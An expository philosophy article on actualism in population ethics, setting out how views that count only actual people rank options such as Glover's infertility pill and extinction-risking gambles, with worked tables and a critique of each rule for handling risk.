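# Actualism about future people and the permissibility of risking human extinction

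## Whose interests count when a choice decides who will exist

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people there will be, and which people. Its standard cases range from whether a couple should have a child to whether there should be later generations at all. Actualism is the view that only actual people count morally, meaning everyone who does or will exist in the world as it in fact turns out. On this view, no one needs to weigh the interests of people who could have existed but never do. This has an odd consequence for human extinction. If one generation brings humanity to an end, the people who would have come after it never exist, so an actualist cannot cite their loss as a reason why the choice was wrong.

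Thornley describes two futures in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. In the Good Future, Earth supports ten billion people a century for a billion years, a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives in all. In the Short Future, a disaster ends humanity a century from now. Suppose the present generation could secure the Good Future for certain, but only by making its own lives barely worth living. A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them, must say that the present generation is required to make this sacrifice. Many people are reluctant to accept this, because the sacrifice would fall on billions of people who exist. If they refuse to make it, nearly all of those who would have benefited will never exist, so it is hard to see who could have a claim against them.

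### Four restrictions on who counts

An example with invented figures helps distinguish the possible answers. Ann stands for everyone alive when the choice is made, Ben for children who will be born soon afterwards whatever is chosen, and Cleo for all later generations. Under the option End, people have no more children after Ben, and Ann and Ben share the available resources. Under Spend, humanity continues and Ann has younger people to look after her in old age, but Ben and Cleo inherit a run-down world. Under Save, Ann and Ben give up some comfort and Cleo does very well. The numbers represent lifetime well-being, and a positive number means a life worth living.

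| Option | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 8 | 8 | never exists |
| Spend | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Save | 7 | 6 | 9 |

Ann is an existing person, meaning that she is alive at the time of the choice. She and Ben are both necessary people, meaning that they will exist whatever anyone chooses. Cleo is an actual person under Spend or Save, like Ann and Ben, but under End she is a merely possible person, someone who could have existed but never does.

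A presentist counts only people who exist now. An actualist counts everyone who ever actually exists, including future people. A necessitarian counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. A comparativist compares outcomes two at a time and counts only people who exist in both. Suppose each adds up the well-being of the people they count.

The presentist counts only Ann and ranks Spend first, then End, then Save. The necessitarian also counts Ben and ranks End first with 16, then Spend with 14 and Save with 13. The comparativist also prefers End to each of the others, because Cleo doesn't exist under End and so doesn't count in either comparison. But Cleo exists under both Spend and Save, so the comparativist prefers Save to Spend, by 22 to 17. Thornley notes that a comparativist needs a further rule to get from these pairwise rankings to a verdict on which of the three options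 are permissible. The actualist's ranking depends on which option people choose. If they choose End, Cleo is never actual, so the totals are the same as the necessitarian's and End leads. If they choose Spend or Save, Cleo counts, and Save leads with 22, followed by Spend with 17 and End with 16.

All four restrictions typically yield person-affecting views, on which, other things equal, there is no duty to create people merely because their lives would be good. All four also have trouble with the people they leave out. In *Population axiology*, Greaves considers two populations that both lie wholly in the future, one in bliss and one in hell. Neither includes any present person, so the presentist must call them equally good, which is absurd. The table illustrates her objection to necessitarianism. The necessitarian ranks Spend above Save even though Cleo exists under both and does far better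 under Save. If End is no longer an option, Cleo becomes a necessary person and the ranking reverses, although nothing about Spend or Save has changed. Against actualism, Greaves imagines two quite different future populations, one blissful and one mediocre. If the mediocre one is actual, the actualist has to rank it above the blissful one.

Even so, Greaves describes actualism as perhaps the most popular approach of this type, and finds few if any serious defenders of presentism. One advantage of actualism over necessitarianism is that it counts everyone who will actually exist. A necessitarian would have to disregard almost everyone in the further future, even when nobody doubts that there will be people then. McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, sets out the reason, which Derek Parfit calls the Identity Problem. Who a person is depends on when their parents conceived them,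 and any large social policy shifts the timing of many conceptions. After several generations, there is probably nobody alive who would have existed under a different policy.

### The procreation asymmetry

The main motive for restricting whose interests count comes from ordinary judgments about having children. Spencer's *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission* illustrates them with two cases. In the first we can create Joy, who would certainly be happy, and in the second we can create Misery, who would certainly be miserable. Nobody else is affected in either case. It seems permissible not to create Joy and obligatory not to create Misery. The procreation asymmetry is the general claim that, other things equal, creating a miserable person is wrong but not creating a happy person is permissible. Jan Narveson summed up the attitude behind it in 1973: "We are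 in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

The neutrality in the slogan is hard to define. It can't mean that a world with an extra happy person is exactly as good as the same world without her. Greaves gives John Broome's argument against this reading. If adding someone at well-being 5 left the world equally good, and adding the same person at 100 did too, then the two enlarged worlds would be equally good, which they plainly are not. This problem makes it attractive to ask instead who would be in a position to complain.

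McMahan, who named the Asymmetry, found that approach in Narveson's writing. Narveson tended to assume that an act is wrong only if it leaves some actual person worse off. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, makes the same point with a button that would bring Eve into existence for sixty years of happiness. If nobody presses it, Eve never exists, and Pummer rules out "ghostly" complaints from people who never exist. If somebody presses a button that creates a miserable person, that person exists and has a complaint. It is a short step from here to actualism, but a little too quick, because the Asymmetry condemns creating the miserable person even when nobody does it, and in that case there is no actual victim.

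Some philosophers think the asymmetry is partly an illusion. Chappell, in *Stable Actualism and Asymmetries of Regret* (2021), holds that there is reason to bring good lives into existence and that the contrary intuition can be explained away. He attributes the remaining sense that existing people should come first to a modest partiality towards them. If he is right, actualism loses most of the support it gets from cases about procreation, since one can favour existing people while still giving everyone else some weight.

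### From Quine to Harman

Philosophers developed actualism for different reasons. W. V. Quine discussed population only briefly, in a passage from an essay on moral values that Gustafsson (2024) quotes in *The Need for Merely Possible People*. He wanted a principle that would favour limiting the population while still protecting the environment for future people, and he found it in respect for the interests of people now unborn, "but only of future actual people". The restriction also suited his metaphysics, because he refused to recognise possible things that never become actual, and a merely possible person with interests would be one of them.

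Mary Anne Warren's *Do Potential People Have Moral Rights?* (1977) replies to R. M. Hare's application of the Golden Rule to abortion. Warren suggested, as a first approximation, that people have a right to whatever it would be wrong, other things equal, to deprive them of, and that nobody can be deprived of something they neither want nor have reason to want. On that account, rights are closely tied to desires, and a person who never comes to exist has no desires. But Warren limited her discussion to entities that exist now and could develop into people, and expressly set aside remoter cases such as the people of the twenty-fifth century. Using her argument to defend human extinction would therefore take it well beyond its intended scope. Thornley finds the view in John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter's *Morality, Potential Persons and Abortion* (1988) presentist, necessitarian and actualist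 at different points.

*Axiological actualism* (Parsons 2002) turned the restriction to actual people into a thesis about value in general. It proposed that one state of affairs is at least as good as another exactly when it is at least as good for the people who actually exist. Josh Parsons wanted this to explain why the welfare a possible person would have can be a reason against creating them but never a reason for it. This version of actualism is the closest to strong actualism, the decision rule that an option is permissible if and only if no alternative is better for actual people.

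In *Creation Ethics*, Harman (2000) aimed to show that someone can hold that early abortion needs no moral justification whatsoever and still think it appropriate for expectant parents to love an early fetus. These views look incompatible if all early fetuses have the same moral status, but under her Actual Future Principle they do not. An early fetus that will become a person has some moral status, and one that will die as an early fetus has none. She anticipated the objection that on this principle "you just can't lose", because an abortion would make itself acceptable by removing the being that could have counted against it. She replied that early abortion is acceptable whether or not the fetus will in fact become a person. If the woman had aborted a fetus that will in fact become a person, it would have lacked moral status, and the abortion would still have wronged nobody.

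Harman differs from Quine and Parsons more than the usual lists of actualists suggest. She holds that a being's actual future determines its moral status, but she judges an abortion that never happened by the status the fetus would have had if the abortion had taken place. On Parsons's principle, we judge an unchosen option by the interests of the people who actually exist.

In *The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status*, Harman (2020) describes Alice, who breaks an important lunch date to see a doctor because otherwise she would create a child who would suffer horribly for several months and die. Alice obviously has a good reason to break the date, but we can't find it by first listing the beings that actually have moral status, since the child never exists. Harman calls that way of looking for reasons the Bad Method. She proposes instead that we ask whether an act would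 harm or benefit anything, and whether that thing would have moral status if the act were done. She accepts that this gives people some reason to create happy lives, and so gives up the idea that a person's happiness is no reason to create them. But she still thinks people are permitted not to create a happy person, because there is nothing bad about failing to act on that reason.

### Whether existing can be better than never existing

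Parsons's principle seems to require comparisons such as "Save is better for Cleo than End", even though Cleo does not exist under End. Spencer calls the underlying assumption Comparability. Under this assumption, a world where a person is happy is better for her than a world without her, which in turn is better for her than a world where she is miserable.

Many philosophers reject this. Suppose an actual person's life is miserable, and a world without her would be better for her. Then, they argue, if that world had been the actual one, it would still have been better for her. But she does not exist in that world, and nothing can be better or worse for someone who does not exist. So a world without her cannot be better for her. The step from the first world to the second relies on a principle called Accessibility, which Broome, Krister Bykvist and Parfit accept. Nils Holtug, Gustaf Arrhenius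 and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject it, as does Spencer, who compares interests to preferences. A person can prefer never to have existed. She has that preference in the actual world, and it makes no difference that she would have had no preferences in the other. Spencer thinks the same is true of her interests.

This seems a good reply, and it fits actualism. If Spencer is right, the comparison between a person's life and her non-existence holds only in worlds where she exists, and an actualist needs it only in those worlds. Giving up Comparability would also make it hard to keep both halves of the asymmetry. If existence can't be better for a person than non-existence, then by the same reasoning it can't be worse. Thornley points out that if, in addition, one outcome is better than another only when it is better for somebody, then creating a person with an awful life is no worse than creating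 nobody. Narveson faced a version of this problem. He held that coming into existence neither benefits nor harms anyone, and McMahan observed that this explained why we may choose not to create happy people but not why it is wrong to create miserable ones.

An actualist who still doubts Comparability can do without it. Earl, in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, reports an analysis by Jeff McMahan on which "it would be better for her never to have existed" is only a metaphor for saying that her life is not worth living. That claim is about the life she has and doesn't compare it with her nonexistence. The actualist can then rank outcomes using Gustafsson's total version of actualism, which adds up, for each outcome, the well-being of the people who actually exist and also exist in that outcome. The totals for Ann, Ben and Cleo used this method. If people choose Save, Cleo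 adds 9 to its total and nothing to End's, and nobody has to claim that End would have been worse for her.

Actualists can no longer defend their view by claiming that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, because Cleo's 9 now makes Save better than End without making it better for Cleo. They can keep the restriction to actual people, but they need another defence for it, such as Quine's refusal to recognise merely possible people.

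### An unrelated debate with the same name

Moral philosophers also use "actualism" for a view about a person's own future choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, a case due to Holly Smith. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and does the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will use a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. But if she agreed, she would never do the review, and the student would get no offer. Actualists conclude that she ought to decline, because she would not follow through. Possibilists say she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

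That dispute does not depend on who will exist or whose interests matter. Gustafsson points out that the two positions called actualism are distinct, and that a person could accept either without the other. For example, someone who counts only actual people could still think the professor should agree to do the review, and someone who counts every possible person could think she should decline.

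## How actualism comes to permit extinction

An actualist can't compare options without knowing who exists, and in the cases that matter here, who exists depends on which option people choose. Strong actualism, which Caspar Hare named in 2007, therefore works as a procedure that begins with the choice itself:

1. Take the option that people in fact choose.
2. List everyone who exists, at any time, in the world that results.
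3. For each available option, including those nobody chose, add up how well the people on the list would fare under it.
4. Permit the options with the highest total and forbid the rest.

In *The Parent Trap*, Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) describe actualism as ordinary act consequentialism with a restriction on whose well-being counts. Ordinary act consequentialism permits an act when no alternative has a better outcome.

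The list from the second step is the same for every option. Someone on the list adds nothing to the total of an option under which she would not exist. If someone is not on the list, she adds nothing to any total, even for an option under which she would have had a wonderful life.

### Spencer's matrix

Spencer sets out the procedure as a matrix. In a slightly shortened version of his notation, a₁ and a₂ are two options, and V₁(a₂) is the value of a₂ if people choose a₁. With n options the matrix has n rows and n columns. With two it looks like this:

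| | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| If people choose a₁ | V₁(a₁) | V₁(a₂) |
| If people choose a₂ | V₂(a₁) | V₂(a₂) |

Each row shows one run of the procedure, with its own list of people. The two rows can differ for an actualist, but they are always identical for a total utilitarian, because everyone who would exist under an option counts towards its value whatever people choose.

Spencer writes C(a) for the set of options that are permissible if people choose a. Under strong actualism, C(a) contains whichever options have the highest value in a's row. Spencer assumes that the same options are available whatever people choose, and that each option would lead to one definite world, with no element of chance.

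Spencer fills in the rows using a rule he calls Perspectival Pareto, which is weaker than adding up well-being. If, given the option people choose, a₁ would be better than a₂ for some actual person and worse for none, then a₁ has the higher value in that row. If the two would be equally good for every actual person, they have the same value. Spencer sets aside other moral considerations, such as rights and equality, when he applies this rule. The rule doesn't settle how the two options compare when a₁ is better for some actual people and worse for others, so an actualist needs a further rule for those cases. In the third step of the procedure, that rule is to add up well-being, as Gustafsson does in the total version of actualism.

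### Joy or Nothing

The simplest example is Spencer's choice whether to create the happy Joy, which he calls Joy or Nothing. If we give her life an invented value of 10, the matrix is:

| | Create Joy | Don't create Joy |
|---|---|---|
| If people create Joy | 10 | 0 |
| If people don't create Joy | 0 | 0 |

If people create Joy, she is on the list and creating her has the higher value, so C(create) = {create}. If they don't, the choice affects nobody on the list, so the options tie and C(don't create) = {create, don't create}.

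Not creating Joy is therefore permissible if nobody creates her, and wrong if somebody does. Spencer accepts both claims. In his view, the intuition behind the procreation asymmetry is that nobody ever does wrong by failing to create a happy person. Strong actualism is consistent with this, because the obligation to create Joy exists only in the world where people do create her, so nobody can violate it. Spencer rejects the further claim, which a defender of the asymmetry might want to add, that even once Joy exists, it would have been permissible not to create her. He thinks the intuition doesn't depend on that claim.

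He finds support in how people would look back on the choice. If they had created Joy, they should be glad, and only creating her would seem worth choosing. If they hadn't, they should feel neither glad nor sorry, and either option would seem worth choosing. This is rather thin evidence, because parents can be glad they had a child without thinking it would have been wrong to remain childless, just as someone can be glad to have done a favour they had no duty to do. Campbell and Kaczmarek find it plausible that not creating the happy person remains permissible whatever people choose.

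### The infertility pill

In Joy or Nothing, nobody gains anything from Joy's absence. Jonathan Glover's infertility pill adds a benefit for the people already alive. The pill makes the life of each existing person go as well as possible but leaves them all infertile, so if the whole population takes it, they are the last generation. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, supplies these levels of well-being:

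| | Refuse the pill | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Each existing person | 8 | 10 |
| Each future person | 10 | never exists |

McMahan uses the case to argue that merely possible people matter. Roberts agrees, but denies that this is enough to make extinction bad. A strong actualist starts from the view that merely possible people don't matter, and the second group are merely possible if people take the pill.

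Roberts imagines far more future people than existing ones. Suppose for simplicity that the groups are the same size, so that one person from each can stand for everybody. The actualist's matrix is then:

| | Total for taking the pill | Total for refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| If people take the pill | 10 | 8 |
| If people refuse the pill | 10 | 18 |

If people take the pill, the list contains only the existing person, who gets 10 by taking it and would have got 8 by refusing. Taking it has the higher total, so C(take) = {take}. If people refuse the pill, the list also includes the future person. Refusing gives the existing person 8 and the future person 10, for a total of 18. Taking the pill would have given the existing person 10 and the future person nothing, for a total of 10. Refusing has the higher total, so C(refuse) = {refuse}.

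So on the actualist's view, each option is obligatory if people choose it. If a generation takes the pill and brings humanity to an end, refusing would have been wrong, because it would have deprived each existing person of 2 units for the sake of people who don't count. If a generation refuses the pill, taking it would have been wrong, because it would have deprived each future person of 10 units to give each existing person 2.

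Taking the pill is permissible if people take it, but not if they refuse it. Spencer calls this attractive permission. In his notation, an option a has attractive permission when a belongs to C(a) but not to C(b) for some other option b. Refusing the pill has it too. In Joy or Nothing, only the option of not creating Joy has it, because creating her is permissible whether or not people create her.

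Under actualism, choosing an option isn't enough to make it permissible. If people choose the pill, future people don't count, but the pill must still be the best option for everyone who does. If the pill left each existing person at 6, the top row would show 6 for taking it and 8 for refusing it, and taking it would be wrong even if everyone took it.

### What the numbers change

Suppose there are n existing people and m future people. If people take the pill, the totals are 10n for taking it and 8n for refusing it, and neither depends on m. The pill is therefore permissible if people take it, whether it prevents a few hundred later lives or the hundred quadrillion in Thornley's Good Future. Even if the pill raised each existing person only from 8 to 8.01, taking it would still be obligatory for a generation that took it. With no benefit, the two options would tie, as they do when nobody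 creates Joy.

If people refuse the pill, the totals are 10n for taking it and 8n + 10m for refusing it, so refusing has the higher total only if m is more than a fifth of n. Suppose that a thousand people are alive (n) and that refusing the pill would lead to only a hundred more (m) before a natural disaster ended humanity anyway. The totals are then 10,000 for taking the pill and 9,000 for refusing it, even counting the extra hundred. Taking the pill is therefore obligatory whatever people do, and anyone who wants humanity to continue for that short time wants people to act wrongly.

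At exactly one fifth, the options tie if people refuse the pill. Spencer discusses a case with the same structure from Roberts's earlier work: either A exists alone with well-being 100, or A has 0 and B exists with 100. Roberts thought the case made trouble for strong actualism. Spencer accepts the actualist's verdict that not creating B is obligatory if people don't create B, and that both options are permissible if they do. His reply rests on a difference of intuition, and it gives readers who share Roberts's intuition no reason to change their minds.

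The two rows of the pill's matrix also depend on different assumptions. Perspectival Pareto alone settles the top row, since the pill is better for every actual person. In the bottom row, existing people do better with the pill and future people do better without it, so the answer depends on how an actualist weighs the two groups. Gustafsson also defines an average version of actualism, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of the actual people who exist in them. If people refuse the pill and the two groups are equal in size, that average is 9, but taking the pill would have given an average of 10. Average actualism therefore ranks taking the pill higher, and it does so however many future people there are, because the average of people at 10 and people at 8 is always below 10.

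On the average version, then, humanity ought to take the pill whether or not it does. On the total version, a generation that refuses the pill is obliged to refuse it, but that result comes from adding up well-being, since both versions count only actual people. The permission to end humanity follows from much weaker assumptions, namely that only actual people count and that what is better for all of them is better.

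Tännsjö (2021) writes in *Who Cares?* that actualism allows people to end humanity but does not require them to. On the total version, this is right in the sense that a generation that refuses the pill does nothing wrong, provided that there would be enough future people. But if people take the pill, strong actualism implies that they were obliged to. Tännsjö avoids this result because, on the actualist view he describes, only acts that people actually perform are right or wrong. If people take the pill, refusing it has no moral status on that view, whereas strong actualism also assesses the options nobody chose.

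### The people who still count

An actualist can still object to how humanity ends, because everyone alive at the time counts as actual whatever happens. Suppose that a war would end humanity and reduce each existing person's lifetime well-being from 8 to 3 by cutting their lives short. If people start the war, each existing person has 3 and would have had 8 in peace, so starting it is wrong even though nobody is left afterwards. But the actualist can't count the loss of later generations as a further reason why it is wrong.

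Roberts doubts that real people could benefit as much from extinction as the pill's users do. They would have to give up having babies and enjoying other people's, and well-being isn't obviously something a pill can provide. She reasonably asks readers to set these doubts aside for the sake of argument, but they limit how often the actualist permission would apply. If extinction made life worse for the last people, some other gain would have to make up for it.

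The gain could come from avoiding a sacrifice. McMahan discusses a case by R. I. Sikora in which nuclear war has left a few sterile survivors whose lives are barely worth living. At some sacrifice to themselves, they could raise many test-tube babies, who would repopulate the world and live quite happily. If the survivors decline, only their own interests count, and declining is better for them. If they raise the children, the children's interests count too, and the children's happiness can outweigh the survivors' sacrifice.

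McMahan thought the example was less damaging to theories that don't require the sacrifice than Sikora believed. The survivors have so little that the effort would make their lives no longer worth living, and he found it hardly repugnant to spare them that. He added that such theories don't forbid the sacrifice. Neither defence helps the strong actualist much with the pill. Existing people would still have a well-being of 8 if they refused it, so the strong actualist can't defend taking it as a mercy to people who are barely getting by. And if they take it, the strong actualist does condemn refusing, although only as an option they didn't choose.

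People born between the choice and extinction count too. Suppose the pill took effect only after one more generation of children. They would have a well-being of 9 if their parents refused it, but 4 if their parents took it, because they would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. These figures are invented, and the groups are again the same size. If the same children would exist either way and people take the pill, the totals are 10 + 4 = 14 for taking it and 8 + 9 = 17 for refusing it, so taking the delayed pill is wrong even if people do take it.

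That protection depends on the children being the same people, which the Identity Problem makes unlikely after a change as large as the pill. If the children born under the pill would not have existed otherwise, they add 4 to the total for taking it and nothing to the total for refusing it. Taking the pill then has the higher total, 14 to 8, although the last generation has less than half the well-being that a different set of children would have had. The children would count against the pill only if their lives were worse than nothing. At −4 each, for example, the totals would be 6 for taking it and 8 for refusing it.

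Tännsjö reports an argument about the last generation that he thinks appeals strongly to actualists, though he believes humanity should go on for as long as possible. There will be a last generation whatever anyone does, because the sun will eventually die, and even if people have spread beyond it by then, so will the galaxy. What matters is therefore that humanity's ending be as happy as possible, and there is no moral point in delaying it. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used this argument against Tännsjö and thought human extinction a trifle, because nobody would be left to lament it.

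Strong actualism doesn't support this indifference about timing. If people refuse the pill, later generations exist, and the total version ranks the later ending above the earlier one by 18 to 10. The earlier ending is better, by 10 to 8, if people take the pill.

### The same pill on other views

The other restrictions on who counts give more uniform verdicts about the original pill. With equal groups and totals calculated by adding, the obligatory option is:

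| View | If people take the pill | If people refuse the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Take it | Take it |
| Necessitarianism | Take it | Take it |
| Strong actualism | Take it | Refuse it |
| Total view | Refuse it | Refuse it |

The presentist and the necessitarian both prefer the pill by 10 to 8, because in this case the existing people are also the only necessary people. Unlike actualism, both views imply that a generation that refuses the pill does wrong, even after billions of happy people have been born because of the refusal. On the total view, refusing is better by 18 to 10. A strong actualist agrees with the necessitarian if people take the pill and with the total utilitarian if they don't.

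The presentist and the necessitarian disagree about the delayed pill if the same children would exist either way. The presentist still recommends the pill, ignoring the children's drop from 9 to 4, while the necessitarian counts that drop and recommends refusing, since refusing gives a total of 17 and taking the pill gives 14.

McMahan discusses a rule, proposed by Jonathan Bennett in 1978, that also permits extinction, but does so regardless of what people choose. Under this rule, whether an act is obligatory depends only on the well-being of the people who would exist if nobody performed it. Whether refusing the pill is obligatory depends on the people who would exist if everyone took it. They do better with the pill, so refusing isn't obligatory. Whether taking the pill is obligatory depends on the people who would exist if everyone refused. Taken together, they do better without the pill,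 so taking it isn't obligatory either. Both options are therefore permissible. But if people refuse, those born afterwards would have to accept that it would have been permissible to take the pill and prevent their lives, even though they would then be as actual as anyone else.

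## What changes when extinction is only a risk

People who take the infertility pill know that they will be the last generation, but hardly any real choice is like that. Thomas (2016) points out in *Topics in Population Ethics* that an act would lead to extinction with anything like certainty only in rather extreme cases, but that many things people do affect the risk. He leaves open how someone who is neutral about creating happy people should respond to such risks.

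Risk is a particular problem for strong actualists, because their procedure starts with a list of everyone who exists in the world that results from the choice. If an option might or might not end humanity, who is on the list depends partly on luck, even after the choice is made. Spencer avoids the problem by assuming that each option leads to one definite world, and Campbell and Kaczmarek build the same assumption into their definition of weak actualism.

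An example with invented figures shows what is missing. People can either gamble or choose a safe option. The figures are each group's total well-being, and "successors" means everyone in later generations.

| | Existing people | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble: catastrophe (20%) | 0 | never exist |
| Gamble: success (80%) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe option (certain) | 40 | 1,000 |

Suppose for now that the successors would be the same people after a successful gamble as after the safe option.

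An actualist could wait for the outcome before drawing up the list. After a catastrophe, the list contains only existing people, who have 0 and could have had 40, so the gamble was wrong. After a success, it contains both groups, who have 1,100 between them and could have had 1,040, so the gamble was right. This doesn't help anyone who has to decide beforehand, and it justifies any reckless gamble that happens to succeed.

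It would be worse to take the list from the outcome but judge the gamble by its prospects, because the gamble would then be permissible if it ended humanity and wrong if it succeeded. After a catastrophe, only existing people are on the list. Their expected total (the average of the possible totals, weighted by probability) was 80 from the gamble and 40 from the safe option, so the gamble was permissible. After a success, the successors are on the list too. The expected total for both groups was 0.8 × 1,100 = 880 from the gamble and 1,040 from the safe option, so the gamble was wrong.

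### Two ways to draw up the list

Strong actualism doesn't contain the missing rule. Total utilitarianism has a similar gap. In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, Thomas imagines a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being under certainty but denies being committed to maximising expected total well-being under uncertainty. An actualist has to decide how to weigh the outcomes and also whose well-being to count in each. There are two natural rules for this.

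Under rule A, the actualist takes each possible outcome of the chosen option, counts only the people who exist in that outcome, and works out how much better or worse off they are than they would have been under the alternative. The actualist then averages the results, weighted by probability. Suppose people take the gamble. In a catastrophe, only existing people count, and they are 40 worse off than under the safe option. In a success, everyone counts, and together they are 60 better off. The average is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 60 = +40, so the gamble is permissible if people take it.

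The successors make no difference to this result. If the gamble succeeds, they have the 1,000 they would have had anyway, and if it fails, they never exist and so aren't counted. The +40 is just the expected gain to existing people, who get 80 on average from the gamble and 40 from the safe option.

Under rule B, the actualist makes a single list of everyone who has some chance of existing if people take the chosen option, then compares the options' expected totals for everyone on it. Successors have an 80% chance of existing if people take the gamble, so they are on the list. The expected totals are 880 for the gamble and 1,040 for the safe option, so the gamble is wrong even if people take it.

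How much risk an actualist may accept depends heavily on the rule. With the same payoffs, rule A allows the gamble up to a 60% chance of extinction, however many successors there would be. Rule B allows it only up to about 5.5%, and that limit would fall to about 0.006% if the successors' total were a million instead of a thousand. A total utilitarian would set the same limits as rule B.

Both rules weigh outcomes by their probabilities alone. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* begins with a decision theory that lets people give extra weight to worse outcomes, depending on their attitude to risk. Such caution wouldn't easily change the verdict of rule A, because existing people would prefer a certain 40 to an 80% chance of 100 only if they treated that 80% as if it were below 40%.

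Under each rule, the safe option is obligatory if people choose it, because existing people and successors then all exist for certain, and the safe option is better for them than the gamble by 1,040 to 880. Under rule A, the gamble is also obligatory if people take it, so the permission to take it is self-justifying, like the permission to take the pill.

### When the successors are different people

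The Identity Problem makes it unrealistic to suppose that the successors would be the same people. Thomas writes that practically everything we do affects, or might affect, which people eventually exist.

Now suppose that nobody who might be born after the gamble could be born after the safe option. If people take the gamble and it succeeds, its successors count in its favour, and the safe option would have given them nothing. Under rule A, the people who exist after a success now get a total of 1,100, compared with 40 under the safe option, so the gamble's average advantage is 0.2 × (−40) + 0.8 × 1,060 = +840. Under rule B, the expected totals are 880 for the gamble and 40 for the safe option, also a difference of 840. The table gives the gamble's advantage over the safe option in each case.

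| Successors | Option people choose | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people | Gamble | +40 | −160 |
| Same people | Safe option | −160 | −160 |
| Different people | Gamble | +840 | +840 |
| Different people | Safe option | −960 | −960 |

Rule B was the cautious rule when the successors were the same people, but now it gives no protection. If people took the gamble, either rule would allow it up to a 96% chance of extinction. At 90%, existing people could expect only 10 from the gamble instead of 40, but the gamble's successors would have an expected total of 100, which would be enough to make it obligatory. Existing people would then be accepting a worse prospect for the sake of people who will probably never exist.

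The gamble's successors needn't even be as well off as the others would have been. If a success gave them only 50 in total, the gamble would still lead by 120 to 40. Spencer discusses a version of this without risk, in which we must create either the happy Joy or a different, less happy person, Lesserjoy, whose life would still be good. On both strong actualism and his own revised version, we are obliged to create whichever of them we do create. He regards this as one drawback of a person-affecting view, and tries to show that it is less serious than it looks. He argues that if we decided separately whether to create each of them, the procreation asymmetry would allow us not to create Joy and would allow us to create Lesserjoy, so it is puzzling if doing both is wrong when we have to create exactly one. Spencer admits that the principles behind this argument can be doubted. The argument also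 defends only the choice of a less happy successor, while the gamble adds a chance that there will be no successors.

Rule B's verdict reverses only if we assume that nobody who could be born after one option could also be born after the other. That may be too strong, because chance affects who is conceived under any policy, and the same possible person might have a minute chance of existing after each option. If exactly the same people might exist after each option, the comparison under rule B is again 880 against 1,040, and the rule forbids the gamble. Rule A's figure stays close to +840, because whoever exists after a successful gamble would almost certainly not have existed otherwise.

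### Objecting to a risk of never existing

With the same successors, the rules differ by 200, which is the 20% chance of catastrophe multiplied by the 1,000 that successors would then miss. Under rule B, an actualist counts this loss against the gamble, although after a catastrophe no successors would exist to suffer it. In the terms Thomas uses in a talk on the asymmetry, a catastrophe has no victims among the successors. Counting the loss is hard to reconcile with the thought that people who never exist have no complaint.

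A defender of rule B could reply that people can object to risks that cause no harm. A pedestrian has a complaint against a drunk driver who narrowly misses her. Successors who exist because the gamble succeeded could likewise object that it exposed them to a 20% chance of never existing, and Spencer's view of interests allows this objection. But the pedestrian's complaint would have been far stronger if the driver had hit her, whereas no successors would have existed to complain if the gamble had failed. The successors can object only in outcomes where they have lost nothing, so their objection is a weak reason to forbid the gamble.

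Rule B also has trouble with very small chances of existing. Suppose that the infertility pill fails in one case in a thousand, and that when it fails, the same children are born as if people had refused it. With the earlier figures and groups of equal size, rule B gives 10.01 for taking the pill and 18 for refusing it, so taking it is wrong. But if the pill never fails, taking it is obligatory for those who take it. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, uses a similar case against a rule that treats a chance of non-existence as a chance of zero well-being. In one option, Adam and Eve both have 10. In the other, Adam has 15, and Eve exists, also with 15, only if a tossed coin lands on its edge. Thomas finds it hard to believe that giving Eve this tiny chance is wrong if we may leave her out altogether. Under rule A, taking the pill comes out ahead by 2 whether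 the pill is reliable or not.

Some of Thomas's other cases are harder for rule A. In one, we must choose between creating Eve with a well-being of 1 only if a coin lands heads and creating her with a well-being of 10 only if it lands tails. It seems very plausible that we ought to choose the second option for Eve's sake, and rule B favours it by 5 to 0.5. Rule A permits the first option if we choose it, because if the coin lands heads, Eve has 1 and would not have existed under the second option. Thomas is unsure what to say about this case, because the asymmetry would let us choose either option if we knew how the coin would land, and it is hard to explain why not knowing should change that.

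Rule A also has the advantage that its verdicts don't depend on how we label people. Suppose a clinic can implant embryo 1, who would have a well-being of 1, or embryo 2, who would have 10. If we implant embryo 1, only that person might exist, and rule B permits the choice by 1 to 0. Now suppose the clinic has also named the embryos Ann and Bea, but nobody remembers which is which. Described by name, either might exist if we implant embryo 1, since it might be Ann or Bea. Their expected total well-being is 1 if we implant embryo 1 and 10 if we implant embryo 2, so rule B now forbids implanting embryo 1. Thomas, drawing on work by Anna Mahtani, thinks there is no easy way to pick out one correct set of labels. Rule A avoids the problem because the actualist compares the options within each outcome, where it is settled who is who.

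Rule A therefore fits actualism better, but it gives successors no protection against the risk. An actualist who wants to protect them needs another reason for caution.

### Cohen's subjective permissibility

Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, starts from a different uncertainty. People who haven't yet decided what to do don't know which world is actual, even when the result of every option is certain. Cohen accepts strong actualism as an account of what is objectively permissible, but thinks that these people should aim at what is subjectively permissible. For each option, they should suppose that they choose it and ask whether actual people would then be worse off than they could have been. Creating a miserable child is subjectively wrong because the child would then be actual and worse off than it could have been. Declining to create a happy child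 is subjectively permissible because the child would not be actual, so no actual person would be worse off.

Cohen doubts that people could form stable estimates of how likely they are to choose each option, though relying on such estimates might seem simpler. Someone who concludes that she shouldn't create a miserable child becomes less likely to do it. On strong actualism, creating the child is then more likely to be objectively permissible. This strengthens the case for creating the child, so she has to revise her estimate again.

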